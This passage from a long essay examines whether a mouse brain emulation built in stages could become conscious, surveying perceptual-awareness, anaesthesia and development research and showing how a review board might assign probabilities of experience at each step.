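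These four levels came from an earlier experiment in which five participants built their own scales. Overgaard and Sandberg (2021) report in *The Perceptual Awareness Scale* that participants could use as many levels as they liked. Some began with six, but could not tell them all apart and dropped a few. All five participants ended with four. A "brief glimpse" means a sense that something was there, without any idea what it was.

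When participants could answer only "seen" or "not seen", they often identified shapes that they said they had not seen, which looked like strong evidence of unconscious perception. On the four-point scale, people who reported no experience did no better than chance, and most of the apparently unconscious perception came from people who had glimpsed something. A yes-or-no test of experience can therefore miss weak experiences, which matters when designing tests for emulations.

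### Why the results disagree

Of 18 experiments between 2004 and 2014 on whether awareness is all-or-none or graded, five found it all-or-none, nine found it graded and four gave mixed or unclear results. The 2024 review *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* still lists studies on both sides.

Part of the disagreement comes from the rating scales. Pretorius, Tredoux and Malcolm-Smith (2016), in *Subjective awareness scale length influences the prevalence, not the presence*, randomly assigned people to one of four scale lengths in a masking experiment. Graded reports appeared on every scale, but their frequency depended on its length. Scale length can't be the whole explanation, since Sergent and Dehaene found both sudden and gradual patterns using the same 21-point scale.

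Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, propose that whether awareness is graded or all-or-none depends on what people are trying to see. Someone who sees a tenth of a red patch still sees red, and red shades smoothly into orange. But someone who makes out three letters of a four-letter word may not see the word, and one word does not shade into another. Windey and Cleeremans therefore expect awareness of colours and orientations to be graded and awareness of words and numbers to be all-or-none.

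They tested this by giving people different tasks with the same images. When 20 people judged either the colour or the value of a coloured number, accuracy and visibility ratings rose more abruptly when they judged the value. In another experiment, people judged either the colour of a word or whether it named an animal or an object. When they judged colour, accuracy rose gradually with reported visibility. When they judged meaning, accuracy was at chance for the lowest visibility rating and about 90% for the middle and highest ratings, as if people had either read the word or not.

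The proposal fits many of the results but not all. In the colour-and-word experiment, people did not use the middle ratings more often for colours, although Windey and Cleeremans expected them to. People also gave graded ratings to Sergent and Dehaene's masked words, although words should be all-or-none under the proposal. The proposal still helps in thinking about suffering because pain, like colour, varies smoothly in intensity and doesn't depend on assembling letters into a word. If it extends to pain, which none of these experiments tested, pain probably fades in and out gradually.

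Another problem with reading graded reports as graded consciousness is that people who report vague perceptions may only be expressing uncertainty, as Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen have suggested. Overgaard and Sandberg reply that people can be very confident that they saw something vaguely, and that false feedback affects visibility ratings and confidence ratings differently. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* (2020) raises a harder objection, that current methods cannot separate graded awareness from all-or-none awareness of graded contents. For example, someone who reports a brief glimpse might be only faintly aware of a shape, or fully aware of a shape that looks faint.

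*Do we need a theory-based assessment of consciousness* (2014) takes the second view of consciousness in general. It holds that wakefulness and the amount of content vary by degree, but that at any moment a person is either aware of something or aware of nothing. The visibility experiments can't test this, because everyone in them was conscious throughout. A participant who reported "no experience" of a word still saw the screen and felt the chair. The experiments show how one item enters or leaves an ongoing experience, but the mouse laboratory needs to know how any experience arises at all.

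### Ignition

Workspace theorists explain sudden awareness as a self-reinforcing spread of brain activity, which Dehaene and colleagues call "ignition". A weak signal travels through the sensory areas and dies away. If the signal is strong enough and the person is attending, feedback from other regions amplifies it, the amplified signal recruits still more regions, and within a fraction of a second much of the brain is sharing the information. Ignition is non-linear, so a small increase in the strength of the stimulus can produce a large increase in activity.

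In 2007 Antoine Del Cul, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene showed 12 people masked numbers and found that a brain wave called the P3 grew sharply, in step with visibility ratings, as the delay between number and mask went from about 33 to 66 milliseconds. Other teams found brain activity that rose smoothly as people recognised more. The P3 may also reflect the act of reporting what one saw. When experimenters compared people who had to report with people who didn't, a late wave of the P3 family appeared only in those who had to report, while a signal over the front and centre of the head at about 250 to 300 milliseconds tracked awareness in both groups.

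In the largest test of ignition, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) worked with supporters of both theories, who agreed in advance which results would count against their theories. Integrated information theorists identify consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and expect its physical basis to lie mainly at the back of the cortex. They also think that ordinary digital computers would have almost no consciousness, whatever software they ran.

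The researchers showed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes to 256 people. They scanned 120 with functional MRI, measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes implanted in the brains of 34 patients. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the image appeared, and another when it disappeared, because the person's experience changes at both moments.

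Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The statistical model could detect this pattern, since it found 10 electrodes in visual areas that showed it. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, which came earlier than predicted. Researchers could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy using prefrontal activity and over 95% using activity at the back of the brain, but prefrontal activity carried almost no information about which way a face was turned.

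Integrated information theory also did badly. Its supporters expected regions at the back of the cortex to stay synchronised for as long as an image was visible, but the researchers found only brief synchronisation. Some activity there lasted as long as the image, but at only 25 of 657 electrodes.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that insensitive measurements can't explain the missing second burst, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared. Workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. The result seriously challenges the claim that every change in experience needs a prefrontal ignition. It is much weaker evidence about whether awareness begins suddenly, because every image was easy to see and the researchers never varied visibility across a threshold.

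*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026) describes similar tests in monkeys and mice. The mouse results will be more relevant to a mouse emulation, although they too will come from whole animals.

### Going under and coming back

Anaesthesia comes closer to the laboratory's problem because it appears to remove experience altogether. In 2012 Laura Lewis and colleagues recorded brain activity in three epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes as they received the anaesthetic propofol. Within seconds of when the patients stopped responding, slow waves of less than one cycle per second appeared abruptly in the cortex. Neurons then fired only during part of each wave. Neurons within about four millimetres of each other kept much of their normal pattern of connections, but the waves in different areas were out of step, which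 disrupted communication between those areas.

This is some evidence against experience in the step 1 column. Local circuits kept much of their ordinary organisation while the patients appeared unconscious, as one would expect if experience needs distant regions to work together. But these circuits behaved abnormally by repeatedly falling silent, which the simulated column might not do. The patients may also have been conscious but unable to respond.

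Responsiveness is an imperfect guide to experience. In a 2017 study of 260 surgical patients by Robert Sanders and colleagues, anaesthetists used a tight cuff to keep the muscle relaxant out of one forearm, then asked the patients to squeeze a hand. Twelve patients (4.6%) did so after the breathing tube was in, and no patient remembered anything of the operation. People under anaesthesia also sometimes dream. So there are states between full wakefulness and apparent oblivion in which a person may understand speech without forming memories, or have experiences without hearing anything.

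Andrew Hudson and colleagues reported in 2014 that as rats came round from the anaesthetic isoflurane, their brain activity stayed in one pattern for minutes at a time before jumping to another. There were many possible routes back to wakefulness, but they all passed through certain patterns. A transition can therefore consist of many abrupt steps.

In 2010 Eliot Friedman and colleagues found that flies and mice lost responsiveness at a higher concentration of anaesthetic than the one at which they regained it. The time the drug takes to leave the body didn't fully explain the difference, and mutations in single genes that affect sleep could widen or narrow it. Friedman's team called this resistance to changing state "neural inertia". Studies in people have given conflicting results. If neural inertia is real, then at some concentrations the same brain, with the same amount of drug, can be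 either awake or unresponsive, depending on which state it was in before.

### How a brain first becomes active

Development is the only natural process that builds a brain from parts, so it is the closest comparison to a component-first roadmap. In human fetuses, fibres from the thalamus begin to connect with the cortex at around 24 weeks of pregnancy. Before and after this, the electrical activity of a premature baby's brain comes in bursts separated by long silences, which shorten over many weeks.

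One part of this process is sudden. In 2010 Matthew Colonnese and colleagues compared premature babies with newborn rats. They found that the visual cortex at first responds to light with bursts of its own rhythmic activity, which amplify the weak signal from the eye. Shortly before birth in people, and shortly before the eyes open in rats, the cortex switches abruptly to a mature response. The switch depends on arousal systems that rise from the brainstem and keep the cortex continuously active.

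This is the best evidence that construction can produce an abrupt change, but the change is in how the cortex processes light, and nobody knows whether experience begins with it. The timing was specific to vision, so different senses may switch at different times. Some physiologists think that low oxygen and sedating chemicals in the womb keep a fetus in a sleep-like state until birth. If so, the parts that experience needs might be in place for weeks before they are used.

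After birth, the signs of conscious perception seem to strengthen gradually, even though the brain's response to a single face is abrupt at each age studied. In 2013, Sid Kouider and colleagues reported on 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months, who saw masked faces for different lengths of time. All three age groups had a late brain response that grew abruptly once the faces were on the screen for long enough, much like the one in adults. This response starts after about 300 milliseconds in adults. It started at about 750 in the older infants, and in the five-month-olds it was weak and started at about 900.

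### From finished brains to half-built ones

The same two patterns could coexist in the mouse programme. Suppose the laboratory builds the long-range connections of step 3 gradually and keeps testing the model with simulated touches to a whisker. In each test, a strong enough touch sets off a sudden spread of activity, or ignition. To use invented figures, the activity reaches 10% of the cortex with a quarter of the connections in place, 35% with half of them, and 90% with all of them. Ignition then has a sharp threshold in the strength of the touch, but the area it reaches grows gradually as connections are added. A workspace theorist who examined only the finished model might wrongly infer that one join had created the ignition.

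Activity in a partly built brain emulation might suddenly become able to sustain itself once the parts have enough connections, so a single join could greatly change what the model does. But self-sustaining activity is not enough to show consciousness. Slices of ferret cortex in a dish switch abruptly between silence and firing every few seconds, and few neuroscientists think they are conscious.

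Injuries and operations give better evidence about what happens when a part of the brain is missing. People who have lost their primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, may say they see nothing in part of their visual field and yet guess correctly what is there, a condition called blindsight. Overgaard and Sandberg report that when one such patient used the four-point scale, the patient rated experiences as vague when guessing correctly, and that another group found the same in a second patient. Losing a part of the brain may therefore only dim an experience that seems to be gone.

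An operation for severe epilepsy produces something much more like a brain fragment. Surgeons cut the connections between a diseased part of the cortex, sometimes an entire hemisphere, and the rest of the brain, but leave its blood supply intact. In 2025 Michele Colombo and colleagues reported on ten children who had had this operation. While the children were awake, the isolated cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep or anaesthesia, and still did months or years later. Cortex without its usual inputs seems to enter a state that, in whole brains, usually goes with little or no experience. The isolated cortex cannot report experiences, so the idea that it has little or none is an inference from whole brains.

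The mouse programme adds the brainstem last, so a biological counterpart of its step 3 model would probably be in the same sleep-like state. A simulation need not be, because modellers tune fragments to match recordings from living animals and can supply the background stimulation that the missing regions would have provided. Two step 3 models with identical wiring could therefore differ greatly in how likely they were to be conscious if only one received this stimulation. A review board that looked only at which parts a model contained would miss this difference.

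Neural inertia adds a complication. If a circuit can settle into either an active or a quiet state, its starting state may determine which one it stays in. Even if a fragment stayed quiet in a thousand runs started from rest, that would be weak evidence about a run started from the recorded activity of an awake mouse.

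## Setting a probability of experience for each step

No brain experiment can yet show whether a given fragment feels anything, but a review board still has to decide whether to allow each step. To estimate a step's expected welfare cost, the board needs a probability that the model has experiences. It could estimate that probability by asking at which step each theory of consciousness would count the model as conscious, and how likely each theory is to be right.

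### From four views to four probabilities

The board starts by listing the views it takes seriously. For each one, it judges the earliest step at which the model would have what that view requires. It then gives each view a weight, which is the probability that the view is right about what a brain needs for experience. The weights add up to 1. Finally, it estimates the chance that software can be conscious at all. The probability of experience at a step is then

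P = *c* × *W*

where *c* is the chance that software can be conscious and *W* is the total weight of the views that the model satisfies at that step.

Suppose the mouse programme's board sets *c* at 0.5 and weights the four views as in this table. All the figures are invented.

| Step | View that the step newly satisfies | Weight of that view | Total weight so far (*W*) | Probability of experience (0.5 × *W*) |
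|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local recurrence | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Loops between cortex and thalamus | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Global workspace | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Brainstem systems | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Theories that rule out conscious software don't belong in the list of views. A board that takes integrated information theory seriously, for example, should lower *c* instead, because no integration step would make a model on an ordinary computer satisfy that theory.

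The finished emulation gets a probability of 0.5 however the board divides the weight, because the weights add up to 1 and the board has assumed that every view on its list counts a complete mouse as conscious. The column's probability depends on both *c* and one small weight, and doubling that weight would double the probability. Arguments about which theory is right therefore matter a lot at the start of the programme.

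These are probabilities of any experience, and a welfare estimate also needs the chance that a conscious model would suffer. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) argues that this is easier to assess, because researchers can ask whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious without settling whether it is. In the mouse programme, a patch of whisker cortex and thalamus has states that stand for touches, but no obvious feature that would make a touch unpleasant. Step 3 adds cortical areas that neuroscientists associate with the unpleasantness of pain, and step 4 adds the brainstem. The chance of suffering therefore probably rises more steeply across the steps than the chance of experience.

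### Judging when a model satisfies a view

The table treats each view as satisfied or not, but the board would often be unsure. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that many theories, read literally, imply that extremely simple systems are conscious to some degree. They think those theories or readings could be wrong, and that any significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation. On a literal reading of workspace theory, a few thousand neurons could contain a tiny workspace if several groups of them shared information through a common hub.

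Other readings are much stricter. According to the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), the workspace model also requires a system to report information to itself, which need not lead to any behaviour. It is unclear whether mice do this. If they don't, even a living mouse would fail the test, which most people would take as a reason to doubt this reading.

The board can handle this by replacing each yes or no with a probability. Suppose it gives the step 2 model a 10% chance of satisfying the workspace view, the step 3 model a 70% chance, and the step 4 model a 100% chance. The workspace view then contributes 0.04 to the total weight at step 2 and 0.28 at step 3. The probability of experience rises from 0.10 to 0.12 at step 2 and falls from 0.30 to 0.24 at step 3.

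Step 4 raises a similar question about the body. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether a faithful emulation needs a body and how detailed the body would have to be. On one view they describe, a simulated body only has to give the brain a working feedback loop with its surroundings, provided the emulated brain can adapt to it. Someone who thinks feelings begin with regulating a body might want much more, such as simulated hunger, temperature and blood chemistry. If the laboratory supplied only a crude body that moved its limbs, the board might reasonably give step 4 a probability below 0.5.

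### Why the probability rises gradually even if experience does not

If consciousness has a sharp threshold and nobody knows where it is, someone building an emulation part by part is like a gardener digging where a cable is buried. The gardener knows that the cable lies somewhere in the top metre of soil, with every depth equally likely, but can't feel the spade cut it. At a depth of 30 centimetres, the chance that the spade has cut the cable is 30%, and at 60 centimetres it is 60%. The cable is either cut or intact at every depth, but the probability that it has been cut rises smoothly.

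The same reasoning applies to a brain that grows step by step. Let *T* be the size at which experience begins. A model of size *n* is conscious if *T* is at or below *n*, so

P(conscious at size *n*) = P(*T* ≤ *n*)

and if the chance and amount of suffering in a conscious model stay the same, the expected welfare cost rises exactly as fast as this probability.

In the mouse programme, suppose that every conscious model would suffer, and that a run would contain the equivalent of ten minutes of severe pain, which is also an invented figure. The expected amount of severe pain per run is then six seconds at step 1, one minute at step 2, three minutes at step 3 and five minutes at step 4. Any actual run would contain either ten minutes of pain or none.

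This removes the review board's initial difficulty, which was that no single join looked like the one to refuse. Getting from the step 2 model to the step 3 model takes 9,750 joins of a thousand neurons each, and the probability of experience rises by 0.20 along the way. If the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of these joins, each has about a 1 in 49,000 chance of being where experience begins. Each join adds very little expected harm, and the board can add up these amounts without finding the threshold.

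The probability doesn't have to rise gradually. If the board were almost certain of the workspace view, and gave it a weight of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, the four probabilities would be 0.005, 0.01, 0.495 and 0.50. Nearly all the increase would come at step 3. The rise in the original example is gradual because the board is uncertain which view is right, and it would become less gradual if the board learned more.

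The formula also assumes that a conscious model stays conscious as it grows, which might be false. For example, a larger model might settle into a sleep-like state that a smaller one avoided because it had stronger background stimulation. In that case, the board should return to the table's method and check which views each model satisfies, instead of assuming that a larger model is always more likely to be conscious.

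### What changes if consciousness is vague

Now suppose that there is no sharp threshold. To isolate the effect of this, assume that the workspace view is right, that software can be conscious, and that the only open question is how much of the cortex the laboratory has to connect to produce experience. Say that a model with fewer than 2 million connected neurons definitely lacks experience and one with more than 8 million definitely has it.

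Someone who believes in a sharp threshold, and thinks it equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 8 million neurons, will say that a model with 5 million neurons has a 50% chance of being conscious. Someone who believes that consciousness is vague will say that the model is a borderline case. If every cut-off between 2 and 8 million is an acceptable sharpening of "conscious", half of the sharpenings count this model as conscious. Both people could draw the same sloping line on a graph, but the first would be plotting the probability that a model of a given size is conscious, and the second the share of sharpenings that count it as conscious.

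They would also disagree about what research could achieve. If there is a sharp threshold, a good enough science of consciousness would replace the slope with a single jump and show whether the 5-million-neuron model is conscious. If consciousness is vague, even the best possible science would show only that the model is a borderline case, and the slope would remain. In that case, a board that postponed its decision until scientists had settled the matter would never get a yes-or-no answer.

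But most of the uncertainty in the mouse programme is about which view is right and whether software can be conscious, and vagueness doesn't affect that. With the table's original weights, the 5-million-neuron model has a 10% chance of being definitely conscious, because one of the two views that step 2 satisfied might be right. It has a 20% chance of being a borderline case, which is the 0.5 chance that software can be conscious multiplied by the 0.40 weight on the workspace view. The remaining 70% is the chance that it is definitely not conscious. On the sharp-threshold view, half of the borderline 20% counts as conscious, so the model has a 20% chance of being conscious overall.

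A board that thinks consciousness is vague should therefore report three numbers instead of two, because combining the borderline cases into a single probability requires deciding how much they count. Counting them as half gives 20%, the same as the sharp-threshold view, while counting them as nothing gives 10% and counting them in full gives 30%.

### How researchers make such estimates

The most direct way to estimate *c* is to ask people who have thought about it. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked how likely it was that some brain simulations could, in principle, have subjective experiences. The median answer was 88% and the mean 81.3%. For machine learning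 systems, such as chatbots, the median was 70%.

Supporters mostly argued that a brain's function is what matters, and that computers could reproduce it. Several made the gradual replacement argument that Chalmers used. Sceptics thought that consciousness might need a biological substrate, or that a future theory might rule out conscious software.

If the laboratory used 0.88 as *c*, its four probabilities would be about 0.02, 0.18, 0.53 and 0.88. That would be a mistake, because the survey question was whether *any* brain simulation could be conscious, including a perfect future simulation of a human brain. The laboratory needs the chance that its own mouse model, with its gaps and errors, would be conscious if the model had the right parts. Caviola and Saad also restricted the survey to digital minds with at least roughly human capacity for welfare, and some participants weren't sure whether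 this restriction applied to the question.

Caviola and Saad recruited participants through digital-minds research groups and AI safety organisations, among others, and warn that the sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds likely or important. They also cite a 2020 survey in which only 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness. A reasonable board could choose the invented 0.5, or a somewhat higher or lower number.

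The most developed published method for setting the weights is the Digital Consciousness Model, which Shiller, Duffy and colleagues built at the research organisation Rethink Priorities and described in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026). It covers 13 "stances" on consciousness, from workspace theory and two versions of recurrent processing to looser ideas, such as that a system is conscious if talking to it is like talking to a person. The researchers treat a system's features as evidence instead of deciding whether it satisfies each stance.

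One model estimates the probability that a system is conscious from experts' judgments of how likely it is to have each of 206 properties, such as representations of itself. For each of 13 stances on consciousness, the model starts from a prior probability of 1/6 and raises or lowers it according to how strongly that stance ties those properties to consciousness. It then averages the 13 results, weighting them by how plausible a separate group of 13 consciousness experts found each stance. The median results were 0.85 for humans, 0.49 for chickens, 0.08 for the leading chatbots of 2024, and 0.006 for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed scripts.

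Shiller and colleagues don't endorse these numbers as probabilities, mainly because the results depend so heavily on the prior. For instance, the evidence about chickens was about 4.6 times as likely if chickens are conscious as if they aren't. With a prior of 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5, this gives odds of 4.6 to 5, or 48%. With a prior of 1/2, it would give 82%. The researchers are more confident in the comparisons, since the order of the four systems stayed the same for every prior they tried.

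This is of limited help to the mouse laboratory. Most people would judge a whole emulated mouse a better candidate for consciousness than a column without using a model. Expected welfare cost depends on the absolute probability, the part of the result that Shiller and colleagues trust least. They have not yet applied the model to brain emulations, though they mention them as a particularly interesting case, and they expect it may be hard to find enough experts to judge such unfamiliar systems.

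The model treats consciousness as either present or absent. In a footnote, Shiller and colleagues suggest that people who think it is vague or comes in degrees could read the output as how determinately conscious a system is, or as its expected degree of consciousness. Neither reading works well for an average across competing theories. A result of 0.3 might mean that the system is clearly conscious on one theory and clearly not conscious on two others. The 0.3 would then reflect uncertainty about which theory is right, not a borderline case of consciousness.

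Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness by the level of description that, on each theory, determines consciousness. The five levels are a system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as a living organism, and its interaction with an environment. The paper then combines a probability for each level with evidence about the system. Depending on the assumptions, the resulting probabilities for current language models range from below 0.01 to about 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues present this range to show how much the assumptions matter, not to estimate the true range.

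Their scheme exposes a weakness in using one value of *c* for every view. Someone who thinks experience depends on computations, as many workspace theorists do, has little reason to doubt that software could be conscious, while someone who thinks it depends on a living body that keeps itself alive has much more. Suppose the board sets *c* at 0.7 for the first three views and at 0.2 for the brainstem view. The step 4 probability is still 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.50, but step 3 rises from 0.30 to 0.42, and steps 1 and 2 rise to 0.014 and 0.14. Two boards could therefore give the finished mouse the same probability of experience while one gives every earlier step a probability 40% higher than the other does.

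### Sandberg's rule of assuming the most

Sandberg offers a rule that avoids weighing theories of consciousness. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes him as advising people to assume that "any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" and to treat the emulation accordingly. Under this rule, an emulated laboratory mouse would get the same protections as a living one.

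This rule is sensible for the finished mouse. It in effect sets the probability of experience at 1, where the board estimated 0.5, and so doubles the estimate of expected harm. That difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, and the rule is simple enough for a laboratory to follow without expert advice.

It is unclear what "the original" is for a fragment. *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes Sandberg's description of emulation, which begins with scanning "a particular brain". In an interview with Gizmodo, Sandberg compared the emulation to "what you're trying to emulate". What is scanned and what is being emulated are the same for a whole brain but not for a column, because the laboratory copied a column but is ultimately trying to emulate a mouse.

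If the original is the whole mouse, the column gets the full protections of a mouse, which is a hundred times the weight that the board's estimate of 0.01 would give it. Because the rule would treat columns and complete mice alike, it would also give the laboratory no reason to prefer running columns, removing the main ethical attraction of building in parts.

If the original is a column cut out of the brain, the best living comparison is the cortex that surgeons disconnected in children with epilepsy. That cortex is in a sleep-like state, so the rule would require very little protection. But the laboratory tunes its column to behave like one in an awake animal, so this comparison probably understates the risk.

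The closest match is therefore a column inside a living, awake mouse. This column helps the mouse feel a touch on its whisker, but nobody knows whether it has any experience of its own. The rule gives no answer because applying it requires knowing the original's mental properties, which are in doubt.

A larger fragment might also resemble an injured version of the original. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after. Gizmodo quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who worried that the first conscious machines could be like infants with severe mental disabilities, who would experience their own deficits and have no one to represent them. A step 3 model might be more like a badly injured mouse than a healthy one, and its experiences, if it had any, could be worse than those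 of the copied animal. The rule assumes that the emulation could feel whatever the original felt, but this isn't always the worst case, because an emulation with errors could feel something that the original never did.

Sandberg's rule is best kept for step 4 and perhaps late versions of step 3. For anything earlier, the board has to weigh theories, despite the problems with doing so.

### Invented precision, missing theories and neuron counts

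The four probabilities in the table look more precise than any real board's estimates could be. Even careful people give inconsistent answers to questions like these. Caviola and Saad asked participants how likely it was that digital minds would ever be created, and later asked how likely it was that they never would be. The two answers should add up to 100%, but for about three in ten participants the total was off by at least five percentage points. If a board can't reliably distinguish 20% from 25%, it shouldn't rely on the difference between 0.02 and 0.01.

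The choice of weights can make much larger differences. Shiller and colleagues got nearly the same results from equal weights as from weights based on expert ratings, because the experts disagreed so much that their average ratings were fairly even. But if the mouse board gave its four views equal weight, the probabilities would be 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.50, and the column's probability would be more than twelve times as high as in the table.

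With equal weights, the probability also depends on how the board divides up the theories. The Digital Consciousness Model has two recurrent processing stances, one about perception and one about feedback loops in general. If the mouse board split local recurrence in the same way, it would have five views with a weight of 0.2 each, and the column's probability would rise from 0.125 to 0.20 without any new evidence about columns. Weights should go first to families of theories, then to versions within each family.

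Any list of stances will also be incomplete. Shiller and colleagues note that their 13 stances leave out panpsychism and theories based on quantum processes, among others, and that the correct theory may be one nobody has thought of. They considered adding an "Unknown Theory X" but didn't, because they didn't know how likely it was or what it would predict.

For the mouse programme, it is worth at least trying to reserve some weight for unknown theories. Suppose the board reserves 10%, treats these theories as equally likely to be first satisfied at any of the four steps, and shrinks the other weights to fit. The column's probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.02, step 2's rises from 0.10 to 0.115, and the later steps' probabilities hardly change. Unknown theories matter most where the known ones give the lowest probabilities, so a very small number for an early fragment deserves the most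 suspicion.

A commenter on *If AIs are conscious, then they likely deserve moral consideration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to choosing weights without looking at the results they produce. The commenter argues that people notice when a model gives an absurdly large result, but not how tiny a weight they would need to avoid it. A board can also work backward from a probability to the weight it requires. Suppose the board finds a 1% chance of experience in a column absurd, since neuroscientists have been running such models for years, and wants one in a million instead. With *c* at 0.5, it would have to give local recurrence a weight of 0.000002. Few people could justify that much confidence against a view that serious neuroscientists defend, even if a column might have too little recurrence to count. A board could reasonably choose a probability between 1% and one in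 a million, but it should look at both the probability and the weight before choosing.

A board could instead use neuron counts, which are measurable, and give each model a share of the finished mouse's 0.5 in proportion to its number of neurons. The column in step 1 would then get about 0.00005, step 2 about 0.002 and step 3 about 0.07. The step 1 figure is about 200 times lower than the one in the table, and it would look more objective.

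*Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, a summary of research at Rethink Priorities, reports no straightforward evidence that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare. It recommends combining the counts with other measures instead of dismissing them. That seems right for the mouse programme, where the board can infer something from a model's size about how much recurrence or broadcasting it could support. But suppose the laboratory attached the cerebellum's 42 million neurons to the step 3 model before adding the brainstem. A board that relied only on neuron counts would raise the probability of experience from 0.07 to 0.37 when the cerebellum was attached, and would barely change it when the laboratory later added the brainstem.

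## Counting harm when it is indeterminate whether anything is felt

The board's estimate of 0.30 for step 3 assumed that a model of the whole cortex and thalamus would clearly have a global workspace, but the finished model might not. Suppose that in the laboratory's tests, a strong touch to a whisker triggers activity that reaches about half the cortex and dies away sooner than it would in an awake mouse. A workspace theorist could reasonably say that the model neither clearly has a workspace nor clearly lacks one.

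The 0.30 then splits, as it did for the 5-million-neuron model, into a 0.10 chance that the model is definitely conscious and a 0.20 chance that it is a borderline case. The board knows how to count the 0.10, but it is much less clear how to count the 0.20.

### Why more evidence would not settle it

J. Robert G. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017), compares two people who spoke to Mary at a party about voting for her. One can't remember whether they promised. The other remembers every word, but their words were ambiguous and they were fairly drunk, so it is a borderline case of promising. The first can ask the other guests, but the second has nothing left to find out, and it would be odd for them to keep wondering whether they really promised.

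The board faces both uncertainty and indeterminacy. Research could help it choose between theories of consciousness, but could not give a clear yes or no on whether a model with a partial workspace is conscious. There may then be no such thing as the probability that the model is "really" conscious.

How confident people should be that a borderline model is conscious depends on their theory of vagueness. Some philosophers think statements about borderline cases are neither true nor false, and Williams argues that these philosophers should have no confidence in either the statement or its denial. Others think such statements are both true and false, and should be fully confident in both the statement and its denial. A third group thinks truth comes in degrees, so their confidence should match the degree of truth. Only this group's confidence can fall between 0 and 1, and it measures how true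 the statement is, not how likely a hidden fact is.

Epistemicists reject all of this because they think there is a hidden fact about whether anything is felt. Timothy Williamson says nobody can know it because small changes in how people use a word would move its boundary, so even a correct guess would be luck. On this view, the board is simply uncertain which side of a hidden threshold a borderline case falls on. If the step 3 model is equally likely to fall on either side, the total is again 0.20.

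Williams doubts that this explanation works for moral words such as "permissible". If two societies used the word very differently, they would think they disagreed about what is permissible, not that they were talking about different things. So the word's boundary doesn't seem to move with usage. He prefers to take indeterminacy as a basic feature of the world, which he thinks also allows ordinary uncertainty about borderline cases. For example, someone who thinks the future is open can still be uncertain in the usual way about whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow.

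### Mild and radical indeterminacy

*Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (Birch, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy. Mild indeterminacy comes from gradual boundaries. For example, the layers of the mammalian neocortex evolved slowly, so some extinct animals probably had a cortex that was only borderline layered. Birch doesn't think this threatens animal ethics, because every living mammal definitely has a neocortex and few living species are likely to be borderline cases.

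Mild indeterminacy may be rare among animals, but that is less reassuring for the mouse programme, because a laboratory that joins circuits a thousand neurons at a time creates in-between cases on purpose. In the earlier example, in which a workspace was borderline between 2 and 8 million neurons, about 6,000 of the 9,750 partial models between steps 2 and 3 would be borderline.

Radical indeterminacy affects whole classes of beings at once. Birch argues that it follows from type-B materialism, the view that consciousness is physical even though nobody could deduce its presence from a physical description. He builds on Papineau's idea that "conscious" may not refer clearly to either a neural or a functional property:

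1. In people, conscious states have a functional property, such as being broadcast in a workspace. They also have a neuronal property, which is the particular brain mechanism that does the broadcasting.
2. The two always occur together in people, so people who apply the word "conscious" to their own states are tracking both.
3. Type-B materialists think that many common beliefs about consciousness, such as that it is irreducible, are false. The remaining beliefs are too thin to show which property the word refers to. Experts can't settle it either, because their textbooks refer readers back to their own experience.
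4. So nothing determines whether "conscious" refers to the functional property or the neuronal one.

Birds, fish and octopuses may have the functional property but probably lack the neuronal one, which seems to depend on the neocortex. Birch concludes that, if type-B materialism is true, it is indeterminate whether many of these animals are conscious. He thinks a conscious being's interests deserve higher priority than those of a similar being that feels nothing, so it would also be indeterminate how much priority these animals' interests deserve.

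Nick Shea suggests that "conscious" refers to whichever property explains the successful predictions people make with the word. For example, people are much more likely to remember something if they saw it consciously. Birch replies that two properties explain this, one in terms of information processing and the other in terms of neurons. Predictions about insects or robots could distinguish the two, but nobody can tell whether those predictions succeed without first deciding which property counts as consciousness.

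An emulation would copy the way a mouse's neurons affect each other, so in that respect it would resemble a living mouse more closely than a bird does. It would have the neuronal property if that property is a pattern of signalling, but not if the property requires living cells. If it does require them, it could be indeterminate whether even the complete emulated mouse at step 4 feels anything.

### Birch's four ways of managing it

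People still have to decide how to treat a being whose status is indeterminate. Birch considers four principles and finds a problem with each:

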